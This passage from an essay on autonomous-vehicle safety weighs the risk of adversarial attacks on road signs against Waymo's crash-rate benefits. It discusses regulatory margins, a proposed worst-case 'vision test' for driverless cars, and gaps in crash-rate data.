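Its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. Even if every crash caused by an attack injured someone, it would take about 21 encounters per million miles to cancel that benefit in the high case, and about 4,600, or one every 216 miles, in the low case. The benefit is smaller for serious injuries, at 0.2 fewer crashes per million miles. If every crash caused by an attack seriously injured someone, 1.3 encounters per million miles would cancel it in the high case. That is one encounter every 750,000 miles, which is still far more often than anyone has reported.

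This argument needs a reliable estimate of the benefit. Waymo has one for injuries but not yet for deaths, and Tesla's figures do not provide one for Full Self-Driving.

Others argue that deliberate failures shared by a whole fleet need an extra safety margin. Koopman points out that regulators can recall a vehicle for one dangerous behaviour even if its overall crash rate is acceptable. Attacks show why the overall rate is not enough. When E is close to zero, so is the product E × M × U × C, whatever the other three values are, so a fleet that every altered sign would fool could have the same crash record as one that no sign would fool. Past crash rates are also a poor guide to the future value of E, because attackers can copy a method that works and may have more reason to try as driverless cars become common.

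The figures support this concern in the high case, where very few encounters are enough, but they do not justify requiring a lower ordinary crash rate. Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes is already about a twentieth of the human rate, but that figure does not measure how its cars respond to an altered sign. Requiring an even lower rate could delay the cars without making them harder to fool.

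A direct test would be more useful. Missy Cummings, who commented on McAfee's taped sign in 2020, told Beene that autonomous cars should have to pass a "vision test". The test could include the most effective known attacks and judge a car by its worst result instead of its average. Any delay it caused would be short compared with the years of delay in the RAND model, and a car that failed could stay off the roads where the weakness mattered until an update fixed it.

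Human drivers would not have to pass an equivalent test, though they can also fail to stop where a stop sign has been stolen, and everyone new to the junction may make the same mistake. But nobody can correct a weakness in millions of people with one update, so it is easier to justify asking more of a machine when its maker can find the fault before selling it and fix every copy.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether attacks will stay rare. Someone who counts only total harm should include the attacks they expect in future, and anyone who wants a margin should count the injuries that a delay would allow. Regulators would need less of a margin if they could spot a rise in attacks quickly. They cannot currently rely on crash rates to spot one, because most companies do not publish the mileage needed to calculate them. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the current data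 system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.
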